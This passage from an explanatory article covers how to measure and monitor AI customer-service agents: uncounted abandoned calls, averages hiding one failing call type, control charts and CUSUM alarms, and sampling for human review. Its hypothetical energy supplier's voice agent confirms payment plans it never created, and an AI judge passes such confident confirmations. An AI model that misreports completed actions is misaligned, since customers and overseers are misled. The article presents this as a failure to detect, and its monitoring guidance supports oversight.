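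The Advocate answered that satisfaction surveys alone don't show why an interaction failed. This is slightly unfair, because the third question is about the result. A more serious weakness is that chatbot users see the survey link only at the end, so anyone who leaves halfway can't answer. The Advocate similarly says that the existing survey of calls to human staff misses people who got cut off or reached the wrong department. It suggests that the IRS invite callers at the start of the call to take part and ask for their contact details, so that it can survey them even if the line drops.

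The IRS was also planning a new overall measure for October 2026. It would add answered calls and live chats to closed paper cases, divide the total by everything received, and present the result as the percentage of inquiries resolved. A caller who got through but received no useful answer would raise the score. The Taxpayer Advocate Service said the measure could be adequate only if it also tracked whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

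#### What the chat tools' records left out

Auditors found even larger gaps in the records of the IRS's text chat. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) covers the chat tools of the department that collects overdue taxes, but the auditors didn't test the department's voice bots. The department had no performance measures for the chat tools, although it had made live chat with employees permanent in June 2025.

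At the end of a live chat, the employee records how it ended. The code "resolved or deflected" covers both people who got an answer and people whom the employee sent to another part of the IRS. The agency leaves out chats that people abandoned before reaching an employee. This makes a considerable difference in the figures for February 2023 to December 2024:

| Chats included | Resolved | Total | Share resolved |
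|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without abandoned chats | 290,181 | 498,846 | 58% |
| With abandoned chats | 290,181 | 635,684 | 46% |

Both percentages are rough. Employees sometimes entered no code for a chat and sometimes several, and the system ended up with 22,628 more codes than chats. One report showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once. Abandoned chats rose from about 34,000 in 2023 to 103,000 in 2024, and although the 2023 figure lacks January, the rise is probably too large to be only a recording error. Leaving out abandoned chats would hide most of the increase in unresolved chats.

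The department's chatbot did have a two-question survey, after which it thanked users and told them the IRS was collecting the information to improve its service. But IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's reply to the Taxpayer Advocate, unless the two statements concern different bots.

### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

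A missing denominator can also affect staffing decisions. In June 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot that asks callers what they need and sends them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July, the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI* reports that the bank explained the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

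The employees' union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this. It says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. In August, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised.

The public statements don't establish how the number of calls had changed. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. In its own statement, in iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bank didn't mention call numbers and said only that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations". SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* reports that the bank's chairman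 later told shareholders, "We made a mistake".

Both sides could have been right about the calls. The bot may have spared staff 2,000 calls a week while the total number of incoming calls rose by more than that. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) gives a figure of about 50,000 phone calls a day across the bank, so the claimed saving would be less than 1 percent. It may have mattered more on the line where the 45 people worked. To judge whether it could do without them, the bank needed to know how many people were calling that line, how many still needed a human and how long those calls took.

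The bank has also built a new customer service platform with Microsoft, in a project that began in early 2024. Microsoft reports that about 84.6 percent of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel". The platform uses Copilot Studio, whose standard reports can count a timed-out session as resolved. Neither company explains how it calculated the 84.6 percent, so it could include customers who closed the chat and phoned the bank the next day.

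### Giving every call a final state

The Social Security audit contains a better model. Its appendix divides all of the roughly 94 million calls that the agency received during the year by how they ended:

| How the call ended | Calls | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| The caller abandoned it | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy signal | 3 million | 3% |

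The energy supplier can draw up a similar table for its voice agent. It should start from the phone network's log, because the agent's own software has no record of calls that never reached it. Each call gets exactly one final state, and the counts for all the states must add up to the total in the network's log. TIGTA recommended a similar control for the tax agency's chats, to prevent employees from leaving the resolution code blank or entering more than one. If the supplier can't determine how some calls ended, it should count them under a separate state instead of leaving them out.

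A transferred call needs a status that shows what happened after the transfer. If the supplier offers callbacks, it should measure how long each caller waits to speak to someone, and count any callback it never makes as a failure to provide service.

A final state still doesn't show whether the agent solved the problem, but repeat contacts can reveal some of the calls where it didn't. For each call, the supplier checks whether the same customer got in touch again about the same problem within, say, seven days:

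| Final state | Calls | Followed by another contact within seven days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Call ended normally with the agent | 8,000 | 640 |
| Caller hung up partway through | 900 | 450 |
| Agent transferred the caller, who reached a human | 800 | 80 |
| Agent transferred the caller, who hung up in the queue | 300 | 210 |
| Recording or transcript missing | 200 | 30 |
| Caller hung up during the greeting | 900 | 270 |
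| Call never connected | 300 | 240 |
| Total | 11,400 | 1,920 |

The first four rows are the 10,000 scored calls. Containment for these is 89 percent, because 8,900 callers never reached a human or a queue for one. But only 7,360 calls, or 65 percent of all 11,400 incoming calls, ended normally with no further contact in the following week. If the repeat contacts were by phone and other weeks are similar, the incoming calls represent only about 9,500 separate problems. A customer who needs three calls to correct one bill can add three passes to the dashboard, so it is fairer to count problems as well as calls.

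#### Matching the contacts

The supplier can match contacts by account number, or by phone number if the caller hung up before giving any details. Matching by phone number will miss people who withhold their number or call from a different phone. The supplier should include web chats, emails and complaints, since a customer who got no help from the voice agent may not want to talk to it again. A language model can compare the reasons for the contacts, so that a question about a bill on Monday and a meter reading on Thursday don't count as the same problem.

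Seven days suits a missing meter reading but is too short for some other problems. If the agent failed to save a payment plan, the customer may not notice until the first payment is due. For payment plans, the supplier should keep checking for repeat calls until a week or so after that date. It also has to wait for the full period before comparing one week with another, because last week's callers have had less time to call again.

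A repeat contact doesn't always mean the first call failed, since the caller may be ringing back with a document the agent asked for. Some people with an unsolved problem never call back, perhaps because they have given up or changed supplier. A falling repeat rate could therefore mean that the agent is solving more problems or that more customers are giving up.

#### Asking the people who left

To tell these apart, the supplier can ask a random sample of callers from every row of the table whether they got what they needed. Suppose it instead surveys only people who stay to the end of a call, and 696 of the 800 who answer say yes. It could then report that 87 percent of respondents had their problem solved. But those 696 people account for only 6 percent of the week's 11,400 calls, so the true share could be almost anything above 6 percent, depending on what happened to everyone else.

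The supplier can survey many of the people who hung up early or never got through by text message, as long as it has their numbers and may use them for this purpose. It should weight the answers by the size of each row, as it did when estimating failures from its audit sample, and report how many people in each row replied. If 30 percent of those whose calls ended normally reply, compared with 5 percent of those who hung up, the supplier still learns little about the people who hung up, and phoning a few dozen of them would probably be worth the effort.

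## How a steady average hides a breakdown in one call type

Even if the energy supplier counts every caller, its pass rate can hide a complete breakdown in one kind of call. In an ordinary week, the judge flags 6 percent of the calls of each type, and the pass rate is 94.0 percent. Then a software update stops the voice agent from saving payment plans. All 400 payment-plan calls fail, and the judge, which misses many failures, flags 160 of them. The table shows that week in three versions:

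| Week | Payment-plan calls flagged | Other calls flagged | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary week | 24 | 576 | 94.0% |
| Payment plans break | 160 | 576 | 92.6% |
| Payment plans break, other calls improve | 160 | 432 | 94.1% |
| Payment plans break, judge can't detect it | 24 | 576 | 94.0% |

The judge now flags 40 percent of payment-plan calls, up from 6 percent. But these calls are only 4 percent of the total, so the overall pass rate falls by 0.04 × 34, or about 1.4 points. If the judge flagged all 400 payment-plan calls, the overall pass rate would still be 90.2 percent.

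In the third row, the update also corrects a common mistake on other calls, so the share of those calls that are flagged drops from 6 to 4.5 percent. Managers see the overall pass rate rise from 94.0 to 94.1 percent and have no reason to look further, although the pass rate for payment plans has dropped from 94 to 60 percent. In the last row, the judge counts the agent's confident confirmations as correct and flags only the 24 calls it would have flagged anyway. Even a separate pass rate for payment plans would then stay at 94 percent.

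### An outage that national figures didn't show

Something similar happened at the Australian phone company Optus in 2025, though it didn't involve AI. At about 12:30 a.m. on 18 September, Optus began a routine firewall upgrade that stopped many calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, for about 13 hours. According to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, the chief executive explained that ordinary calls were connecting and national call volumes "did not raise any red flags". Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls.

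An independent review found that 455 of 605 emergency calls had failed, according to the news agency AAP. It also found that staff had explained away early alerts, so the averages were not the only problem. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), reports that the review identified at least ten mistakes in the upgrade.

Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls from all networks, didn't notice the missing calls either. It told an inquiry that it answers about 32,000 calls a day and that the drop was within normal variation, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The 455 failed calls were about 1.4 percent of an average day's total.

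Optus then began monitoring the number of emergency calls and their failure rate in each state 24 hours a day, according to a company statement that Australia's Department of Infrastructure later released. A failure rate calculated for emergency calls alone would have been about 75 percent during the outage.

### Weak groups in tests of voice agents

Voice agents can perform unevenly across call types. In the simulated bank calls that Meyer and colleagues ran, agents completed 65.8 percent of the simple calls but only 52.2 percent of the complex ones, which were the weakest group for every agent. They did much worse on the replacement-card scenario, which they handled correctly in only one of 33 calls. Those calls made up 1 percent of the 3,300 test calls, so fixing the scenario completely would have raised the overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

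Accuracy can also differ widely between languages. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) extends the earlier ServiceNow test to other languages. *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written news summary, gives the results for six voice agents on 213 scenarios. Accuracy averaged 17 points lower than in English, but the gap ranged from 6 points in German to 35 in Japanese. If 3 percent of a company's calls were in Japanese and the rest in English, a 35-point gap would lower its overall accuracy by only about one point.

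These are simulations, and companies rarely publish results for each type of call, so it is hard to tell how often a deployed voice agent has failed one group of callers while its average score held steady.

### Averages over criteria and over weeks

The pass rate averages over calls. Many dashboards also average over criteria, which can produce a higher score than the share of calls with no problems. In its audit of 200 tax calls, TIGTA found 63 problems of four types. If no call had the same problem twice, the calls passed 737 of 800 checks (four per call), or 92 percent. But only 74 percent of the calls had no problems.

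The average over criteria depends only on the number of problems, not on how they are distributed across calls. The same 63 problems could have affected anywhere from 22 to 63 callers. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that simple averaging can hide major failures on individual measures.

Averaging over weeks hides brief failures. If the supplier's payment plans break for one week in a 13-week quarter, and the judge flags 40 percent of payment plan calls that week, the quarterly pass rate across all calls is 93.9 percent. Even the quarterly rate for payment plans alone is 91.4 percent, which looks like a slight weakness even though 400 calls failed in one week.

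The phone service of the US tax agency, the IRS, shows how a yearly average can hide large differences between months. Its Level of Service measure is meant to show how often callers who ask for an employee reach one. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) puts it at 65 percent for the main phone lines in the year to September 2024. The monthly figure was 92 percent in January and 48 percent in June. The IRS widely reported the 88 percent it achieved during the tax filing season, when it moves employees from other work to the phones, but not the yearly or June figure.

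### When the mix of calls changes

A pass rate can also change because people call about different things. Suppose the supplier's agent is better at some types of call than others, and a reminder to customers brings in many more meter readings, which are easy:

| Call type | Week 1: calls | Week 1: pass rate | Week 2: calls | Week 2: pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bills | 5,000 | 92% | 3,000 | 91% |
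| Meter readings | 2,600 | 98% | 5,000 | 97% |
| Moving home | 2,000 | 96% | 1,800 | 95% |
| Payment plans | 400 | 83% | 200 | 80% |
| Total | 10,000 | 94.0% | 10,000 | 94.5% |

Every type of call got worse, yet the total improved, because half the calls in the second week were of the easiest type. This is Simpson's paradox. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains that it involves no logical contradiction. The totals give each call type a different weight in the two weeks, so they aren't directly comparable.

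An average can hide a decline even when the mix of calls stays the same. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training language models to be fairer about one attribute makes them less fair about others. The overall results showed no such harm, but on questions with ambiguous contexts, results were significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper relates this to Simpson's paradox, but the pattern is closer to the supplier's broken payment plans, where good results elsewhere hide bad ones.

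#### Holding the mix fixed

To remove the effect of the mix, the supplier can apply each week's pass rates to the same set of calls:

fixed-mix pass rate = sum over call types of (share of calls in week 1 × pass rate this week)

With the first week's mix of calls, the second week's pass rate would be 0.50 × 91 + 0.26 × 97 + 0.20 × 95 + 0.04 × 80, or 92.9 percent. The agent's performance therefore lowered the pass rate by 1.1 points, while the easier mix raised it by 1.6. Using the second week's mix for both weeks gives almost the same drop, from 95.5 to 94.5 percent.

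The supplier should normally keep the reference mix for about a year, since changing it every week would bring the problem back. It also has to define the call types narrowly enough. If simple questions about due dates replace disputes over wrong bills, the pass rate for billing calls can rise even if the agent gets worse at both. A fixed mix still gives payment plans a weight of only 4 percent, so it would not have revealed the breakdown at the start.

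#### Changing what the average covers

A company can raise its average by moving a difficult type of call out of it. In 2016, the IRS stopped counting the phone line for people who owe tax or want to pay in instalments in its main measure, Level of Service. Two years later, the Taxpayer Advocate Service pointed out that this had allowed the agency to report a higher Level of Service while fewer than half of the callers on that line got through to someone.

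The energy supplier would see the same effect if it sent all payment-plan calls to human staff. Leaving these calls out of the first week in the table raises the pass rate from 94.0 to 94.5 percent, even though the agent handled the remaining calls no better. Sending the calls to people may well be best for the callers, but the supplier should recalculate earlier weeks without them before claiming that the agent has improved.

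Test traffic can have a similar effect. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a text agent that writes business reports for Chinese-speaking users. Before measuring its performance, the team removed 16.1 percent of the turns, which came from an internal test account or from users clicking on suggested prompts. The software had stored finished reports for those prompts, so only 0.2 percent of them failed to complete, compared with 7.9 percent of real requests. A supplier that phones its own agent with standard test questions should leave those calls out of the pass rate.

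### Equal calls, unequal harm

A pass rate gives every failed call the same weight. Suppose the rubric fails two calls. In one, the agent greets the customer curtly. In the other, a customer says that they can't pay and need electricity for a dialysis machine at home, but the agent doesn't record this, and the supplier later cuts off the power. Each call lowers the weekly pass rate by 0.01 points.

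Suppose 200 calls fail one week because of a curt greeting. The next week, only 100 fail for that reason, but five vulnerable customers lose their electricity. If all other failures stay the same, the pass rate rises by almost one point. Almost everyone would consider losing power more than 20 times as bad as a curt greeting, so for them the five disconnections outweigh the 100 fewer curt greetings, and the second week is worse.

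The supplier could build this into a score by weighting each type of failure by its harm. If a disconnection counts as much as 100 curt greetings, total harm rises from 200 to 600 between the two weeks. If it counts as much as ten, total harm falls from 200 to 150. The result depends heavily on a weight that someone has to choose, and a few calls can account for most of the total. Such weights help decide what to repair first, but for the most serious failures it makes more sense to report the number of cases and investigate each one.

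Regulators may count this way too. ACMA (2026), Australia's communications regulator, is suing Optus over the Triple Zero outage and alleges that the company breached its duties on 1,005 occasions. The court can impose a penalty of up to A$250,000 for each contravention, regardless of how many ordinary calls connected that day. ACMA's count is higher than the review's 455 failed calls, and ACMA doesn't explain the difference in its announcement.

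A simpler alternative is to give each type of call equal weight. In the week when payment plans broke and other calls improved, the average of the four pass rates would be 86.6 percent instead of 94.1. This makes problems in rare types easier to see, but it gives 400 payment-plan calls as much influence as 5,000 calls about bills, and the average changes if someone splits one type into two.

The supplier can also count customers rather than calls. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, the same failures affected 3.6 percent of turns, 5.6 percent of sessions and 10.3 percent of users. Frequent users have more chances to run into a failure, so a low failure rate per call can still mean that many customers have had a bad call.

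### What a headline number is good for

Managers still need a single number to compare this month with last month or one version of the agent with another. Senior executives can follow it without studying 40 charts, and reporting the same number each time makes it harder for whoever runs the service to pick a flattering one.

The IRS's Level of Service was only 15 percent in the 2022 filing season, and the Treasury secretary set a target of 85 percent for the next. The agency hired about 5,000 more people to answer phones and reported that it had met the target. Congress provided the money, so the target can't explain all of the improvement, but it gave the public a simple promise to check.

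The same target drew attention away from the lines it didn't cover. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) gives these results for the 2024 filing season:

| Phone lines | Level of Service | Average time on hold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main lines, included in the headline | 88% | 3 minutes |
| Other lines | 36% | 21 minutes |
| All lines | 63% | 8 minutes |

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) reported that the IRS did not fully staff or prioritise two of the other lines during the filing season because they fell outside the measure. As a result, some of the most vulnerable callers, including victims of identity theft and people in financial hardship, got some of the worst service. Meanwhile, employees on the main lines had to sit and wait for calls. The IRS later lowered its target modestly so that these employees could process more paperwork.

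The gap remained in 2026. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) gives a Level of Service of 73 percent for the main lines. Across the ten busiest lines, the share of calls that an employee answered ranged from 78 percent for tax law to 19 percent for people whose returns the IRS had held over suspected identity theft. Employees answered 31 percent of calls on the line for instalment agreements and unpaid tax, after an average wait of 45 minutes.

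The 73 and 31 percent figures are not directly comparable, because Level of Service leaves out calls that automation handles and calls that people abandon early. In 2024, employees answered 32 percent of all calls to the main lines and 29 percent of those to the other lines, a much smaller gap than the one between 88 and 36 percent. A company that breaks down its headline number should therefore use the same definition for every part.

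TIGTA recommended in 2025 that the IRS widely publish the results for all its staffed lines throughout the year. The agency refused, arguing that waiting times for more than 100 lines would confuse the public and that updating them would be a burden. A list that long probably would confuse people, but the IRS could publish a few totals and the worst-performing lines. TIGTA noted that managers already monitored the average waiting time across all lines, so publishing it should take little extra work.

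#### What to show beside it

The supplier's managers could put four more figures next to the pass rate. In the week when payment plans broke and other calls improved, they would see this:

| Figure | Week before | This week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass rate | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Pass rate with a fixed mix of calls | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Lowest pass rate for any call type | 94.0% | 60.0% (payment plans) |
| Payment plans the agent confirmed but never created | 15 | 300 |
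| Incoming calls without a score | 1,400 | 1,400 |

If the judge couldn't detect the fault, the third row would stay at 94 percent, but the fourth would still jump to 300 because it comes from the account records.

The supplier should also use the separate figures when it decides whether to release a new version of the agent. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* reports its measures side by side instead of combining them into one weighted score. It requires a new version to show no significant decline on any measure and no breach of the most basic rules. Under a similar policy, the supplier would not release an update that improved 9,600 calls about other matters but stopped the agent from saving payment plans.

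## Setting alarms and choosing calls for human review

Separate pass rates can reveal broken payment plans, but only if they are checked every day. Software can do this, as long as the energy supplier decides which groups of calls to watch, how large a change should raise an alarm, and who responds. The supplier also has to choose which calls its reviewers hear, since they have time for only a small share of the 10,000.

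### Choosing the slices

A slice is a subset of calls that share a feature, and the most useful slices contain calls that tend to break together. Five features cover most of the faults described so far:

- call type, such as payment plans
- language
- the action the agent attempted, such as creating a plan or taking a payment
- software version, including the versions of the speech recogniser and the judge
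- time, since some faults last only a few hours

The supplier should assign the call type according to what the caller wanted. If the type depends on what the agent did, an agent that mistakes payment-plan requests for billing questions will have those failures counted under billing. For the same reason, attempted actions should include those that the account system rejected. The logs must contain all of this information. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent safety, recommends recording the versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and its policy for each session, along with every tool call and error.

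Slices become tiny when a company combines too many features. Suppose the supplier has four call types, three languages, ten actions, two software versions and six periods of the day. Slicing by one feature at a time gives 25 slices. Combining all five features gives 1,440, with about seven calls each, too few to show anything. Adding slices that combine two features, such as payment plans handled by the new version, is a reasonable compromise and brings the total to 255.

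### Severe failures

Some failures are so serious that the supplier should act on a single confirmed case. Each needs its own alarm and a response agreed in advance:

| Severe failure | What raises suspicion | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads out account details to an unverified caller | Tool log shows no successful identity check | Block account look-ups without a check |
| Agent ignores a caller who depends on medical equipment | Transcript mentions the equipment, but the account has no note of it | Phone the customer and correct the account |
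| Agent takes a payment the caller didn't agree to | Payment differs from the amount in a second transcript | Refund it and suspend payments by voice agent |
| Agent ignores a report of a gas smell | Word search in both transcripts | Phone the caller at once and send such calls to people |

A person has to confirm each suspected case quickly, so there can't be more cases than reviewers can handle. If the judge wrongly reports a privacy breach on 1 percent of good calls, reviewers will get almost 100 false alarms a week for that failure alone. A software rule that looks for a missing identity check in the tool log should produce far fewer.

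The response to an alarm can also do harm. Sending all payment-plan calls to people protects callers only if enough people are available to answer. Similarly, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues that switching off an AI judge that blocks unsafe outputs in medicine may remove a safeguard, so a hospital should verify the fallback before release. The paper also recommends a review after any report of serious harm or the return of a known failure, without waiting for a statistical threshold.

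### A control chart for common failures

The judge flags about 24 payment-plan calls even in an ordinary week, so acting on every common failure would be pointless. The supplier needs to know when the weekly count is higher than chance would explain. A control chart plots that count against its usual level, with limits above and below. In SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a statistics software manual, the default limits are three standard errors from the average.

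For a count of flagged calls, the standard deviation is:

standard deviation = √(number of calls × usual flag rate × (1 − usual flag rate))

With 400 payment-plan calls and a usual flag rate of 6 percent, this is √(400 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 4.75. The upper limit is 24 + 3 × 4.75, or about 38. Suppose the judge flags 48 payment-plan calls one week, while the other call types stay at their usual level:

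| | Calls | Expected flags | Standard deviation | Upper limit | Flags this week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment plans | 400 | 24 | 4.75 | 38 | 48 |
| All calls | 10,000 | 600 | 23.7 | 671 | 624 |

The payment-plan chart raises an alarm, but the company total is only one standard deviation above normal. If the judge's sensitivity is still 0.40 and its specificity 0.97, about 97 payment-plan calls failed that week, compared with 32 in a normal week.

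The limits depend on the number of calls. With only 200 payment-plan calls, the upper limit would be 22 flags, or 11 percent of calls, compared with 9.6 percent for 400 calls. The usual rate should come from weeks in which human reviewers found the service acceptable, or an old fault will count as normal. The formula also assumes that calls fail independently and at a constant rate, but a price rise can bring in many difficult calls at once. If ordinary weeks vary more than the formula predicts, the supplier should base the limits on the variation it has seen.

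A daily chart would raise the alarm on the first day of a complete breakdown, without waiting for a week of data. The supplier gets about 57 payment-plan calls a day, and the judge usually flags three or four of them. If all 57 failed, it would flag about 23.

### Small slices and slow drift

These limits rely on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small counts. According to eCampusOntario's open textbook, each sample needs at least five expected failures, which here means flagged calls. At a flag rate of 6 percent, that takes 84 calls. If the supplier gets 50 calls a week in Polish, it can expect only three flags, so a weekly sample is too small for these limits.

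For a slice like this, software can calculate the exact probability. The chance of nine or more flags among 50 calls is about 0.3 percent, so nine is a sensible weekly limit. The supplier can also pool four weeks, which gives 200 calls, 12 expected flags and a limit of 22. Using both limits is better than choosing one. Pooling makes a lasting, moderate increase easier to spot, but it makes a fault that began this week harder to spot because the other three weeks of calls were unaffected.

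Larger slices can also get worse too gradually for an ordinary control chart. Minitab's *Assistant Attribute Control Charts*, from another maker of statistics software, adds a rule that raises an alarm when nine points in a row fall on the same side of the average. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can be faster because it adds up small excesses from week to week. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the usual formula, which for the supplier's flags is:

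new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + flags this week − expected flags − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from accumulating. With 24 expected flags, an allowance of 2.5 and an alarm limit of 20, a slow decline might look like this:

| Week | Flags | Change in total | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 28 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 31 | +4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 27 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
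| 4 | 33 | +6.5 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 29 | +2.5 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 34 | +7.5 | 23.0 |

No single week comes near the ordinary limit of 38, but the running total passes 20 in the sixth week. A lower limit would catch the decline sooner but also cause more false alarms.

Another version of the chart updates after every case, which suits rare failures. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* used it to track newborn babies with low Apgar scores, a sign of poor health at birth. The usual rate was 0.44 percent, and over a year the chart detected a rise to 27 cases when about 17 were expected. If such a chart is set to detect a doubling of the rate, each failure adds 0.693 to the total and each good case subtracts about 0.0044, so it takes about 156 good cases to cancel one failure.

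The supplier can also use a CUSUM to monitor the judge by tracking how often reviewers disagree with it on randomly chosen calls. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes this for medical systems. Growing disagreement can come from a change in the judge, the agent or the calls.

### False alarms from hundreds of slices

According to Minitab, limits of three standard deviations give a false alarm 0.27 percent of the time. That is negligible for one chart, but 255 charts would produce about 0.7 false alarms a week, or 36 a year. Widening the limits to 3.6 standard deviations would in theory cut this to about four a year, though small slices would give somewhat more. It would also raise the limit for payment plans from 38 flags to 41, so 48 flags would still set off an alarm.

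The supplier could keep limits of three standard deviations for the 25 basic slices and use wider limits for the 230 pairs. It should also group related alarms, because one fault can trigger the charts for payment plans, for the new software version and for both together, and investigating each alarm separately would waste time.

England's hospitals have used a system of this kind since 2007. Imperial College London runs CUSUM charts on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports around 135 hospital trusts, which makes up to about 16,500 combinations of trust and group. According to Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, the system limits alerts by using a threshold with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm over 12 months, and by withholding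 alerts when fewer than five deaths were expected or when the trust received the same alert in the previous nine months.

The charts produced 860 alerts in nine and a half years, or about 90 a year. At the stated threshold, chance alone would explain at most about 16 of these. The hospital regulator asked trusts to investigate 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013, and the trusts found care they could improve in 106 cases (69 percent). In 38 cases, they thought the failings might have affected patients. Cecil and colleagues include people who run the system. Their study has no comparison group, and reviewers who examine a couple of dozen patients' notes might find something to improve at any hospital, so 69 percent probably overstates how often the alarms were right.

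Delay is also a risk for the supplier. The letter reached the hospital a median of 15 weeks after the chart crossed its threshold. An alarm about payment plans would be of little use that late, because customers would already have missed several payments.

### Finding slices nobody named

A fault may affect a group the supplier never thought to watch, such as callers who have just had a smart meter fitted. The supplier can look for such groups by searching the call records for combinations of features that are unusually common among failures. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on retesting AI systems after a change, describes a tool called SliceTeller that searches a model's predictions and metadata in this way.

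If the logs don't contain the relevant feature, the supplier can look for patterns in the text of failed calls, complaints and the judge's notes. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) does this with support chats about cloud computing. A language model divides each chat into topics, extracts the customer's concerns and removes repetitions. Software then groups similar concerns, and the model gives each group a title.

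The supplier should compare a group's failure rate with that of other calls, because the largest group among failed calls may just reflect a common subject. If 30 percent of failed calls mention direct debits, but so do 30 percent of good calls, direct debits are a common subject in both. The supplier should also include complaints and repeat callers in the grouping, because the calls that the judge flagged can't reveal a failure it always misses.

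*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI in which some AI agents read a small sample of logs and propose patterns, and others test each pattern against every log and report how common it is. Six engineers who used its report on a spreadsheet agent raised the agent's success rate on new tasks from 27 to 57 percent, while six who used a report from a simpler system raised it to 43 percent. On a harder set of office tasks, the difference between the groups was only two points and could have been chance. The engineers in each group shared a single report, so one unusually good report could explain much of the result. A report cost about $17 for the spreadsheet tasks and $174 for the office tasks, so the supplier could afford to try one on a week's failed calls.

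#### Betting on what has changed

These methods search a fixed collection of calls. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, look for unnamed changes as new texts arrive, while still controlling false alarms. A language model extracts key phrases, groups them, and proposes yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. Software bets that "yes" will be more common in the next text than in a reference set from before the change:

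new evidence = (1 + old evidence) × (1 + stake × (answer for this text − average answer in the reference set))

A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. Suppose 10 percent of the supplier's reference calls mention smart meters, and the stake is 0.5. Each new call that mentions them multiplies the evidence by 1.45, and every other call multiplies it by 0.95. If the true rate is still 10 percent, these multipliers average exactly 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. If the rate rises to 40 percent, the evidence should pass 1,000 within several dozen calls. If the alarm is set at 1,000 and nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 calls. The software can change its question as it learns, as long as it chooses each question before seeing the next call.

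This guarantee is exact only if the reference set is very large, but in the paper's tests 30 texts were enough. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52 to 88 percent. The method found the right question and detected the change sooner than monitors that checked for something chosen in advance.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on notes that an AI system had drafted for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known update. It again beat the fixed monitors. A version that compared the texts' overall numerical representations detected the update faster than the version based on questions, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The hospital's staff still found the questions more useful because they showed what had changed.

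The changes the method detects may be improvements, and many of the doctors thought the update had made the notes better. A question can also pick up something that accompanies the real cause of a change. Small changes may be harder to detect, since the change in the restaurant reviews affected about a third of the texts, while payment-plan calls make up only 4 percent of the supplier's traffic. The supplier would probably do better to run the method separately on each call type, or only on failed calls, and have a person interpret the results.

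### Dividing the reviewers' time

A random sample of 200 calls would contain only about eight payment-plan calls. If the supplier instead draws 50 from each of the four call types, it gets 50. Suppose reviewers find these failures in the week of the alarm:

| Call type | Share of all calls | Failures among 50 reviewed | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bills | 50% | 4 | 8% | 4.0 points |
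| Meter readings | 26% | 3 | 6% | 1.6 points |
| Moving home | 20% | 4 | 8% | 1.6 points |
| Payment plans | 4% | 12 | 24% | 1.0 points |

The reviewers found 23 failures in 200 calls, or 11.5 percent, but calls about payment plans make up a quarter of the sample. Weighting each group's failure rate by the group's share of all calls gives 8.1 percent.

The equal split cuts the margin of error for the payment plan estimate from 30 points to about 12, but raises the margin for the overall estimate from 3.8 points to 4.4. That seems worthwhile for a company looking for faults in particular kinds of call.

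More complicated sampling plans can save some labour. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that offers several, including Neyman allocation, which takes more items from large and variable groups. But Neyman allocation is designed to make the overall average as precise as possible, so with the failure rates in the table it would assign only about 13 of the 200 reviews to payment plans. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that taking fewer human labels where the AI judge is reliable, and more where it isn't, would cut the number needed by up to 12.9 percent. An equal split is a sensible start, and the supplier can adjust it later.

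#### Looking for rare failures

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If one call in 1,000 has a particular fault, the supplier would need to review about 3,000 random calls for a 95 percent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95). At 200 calls a week, that would take 15 weeks, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the fault.

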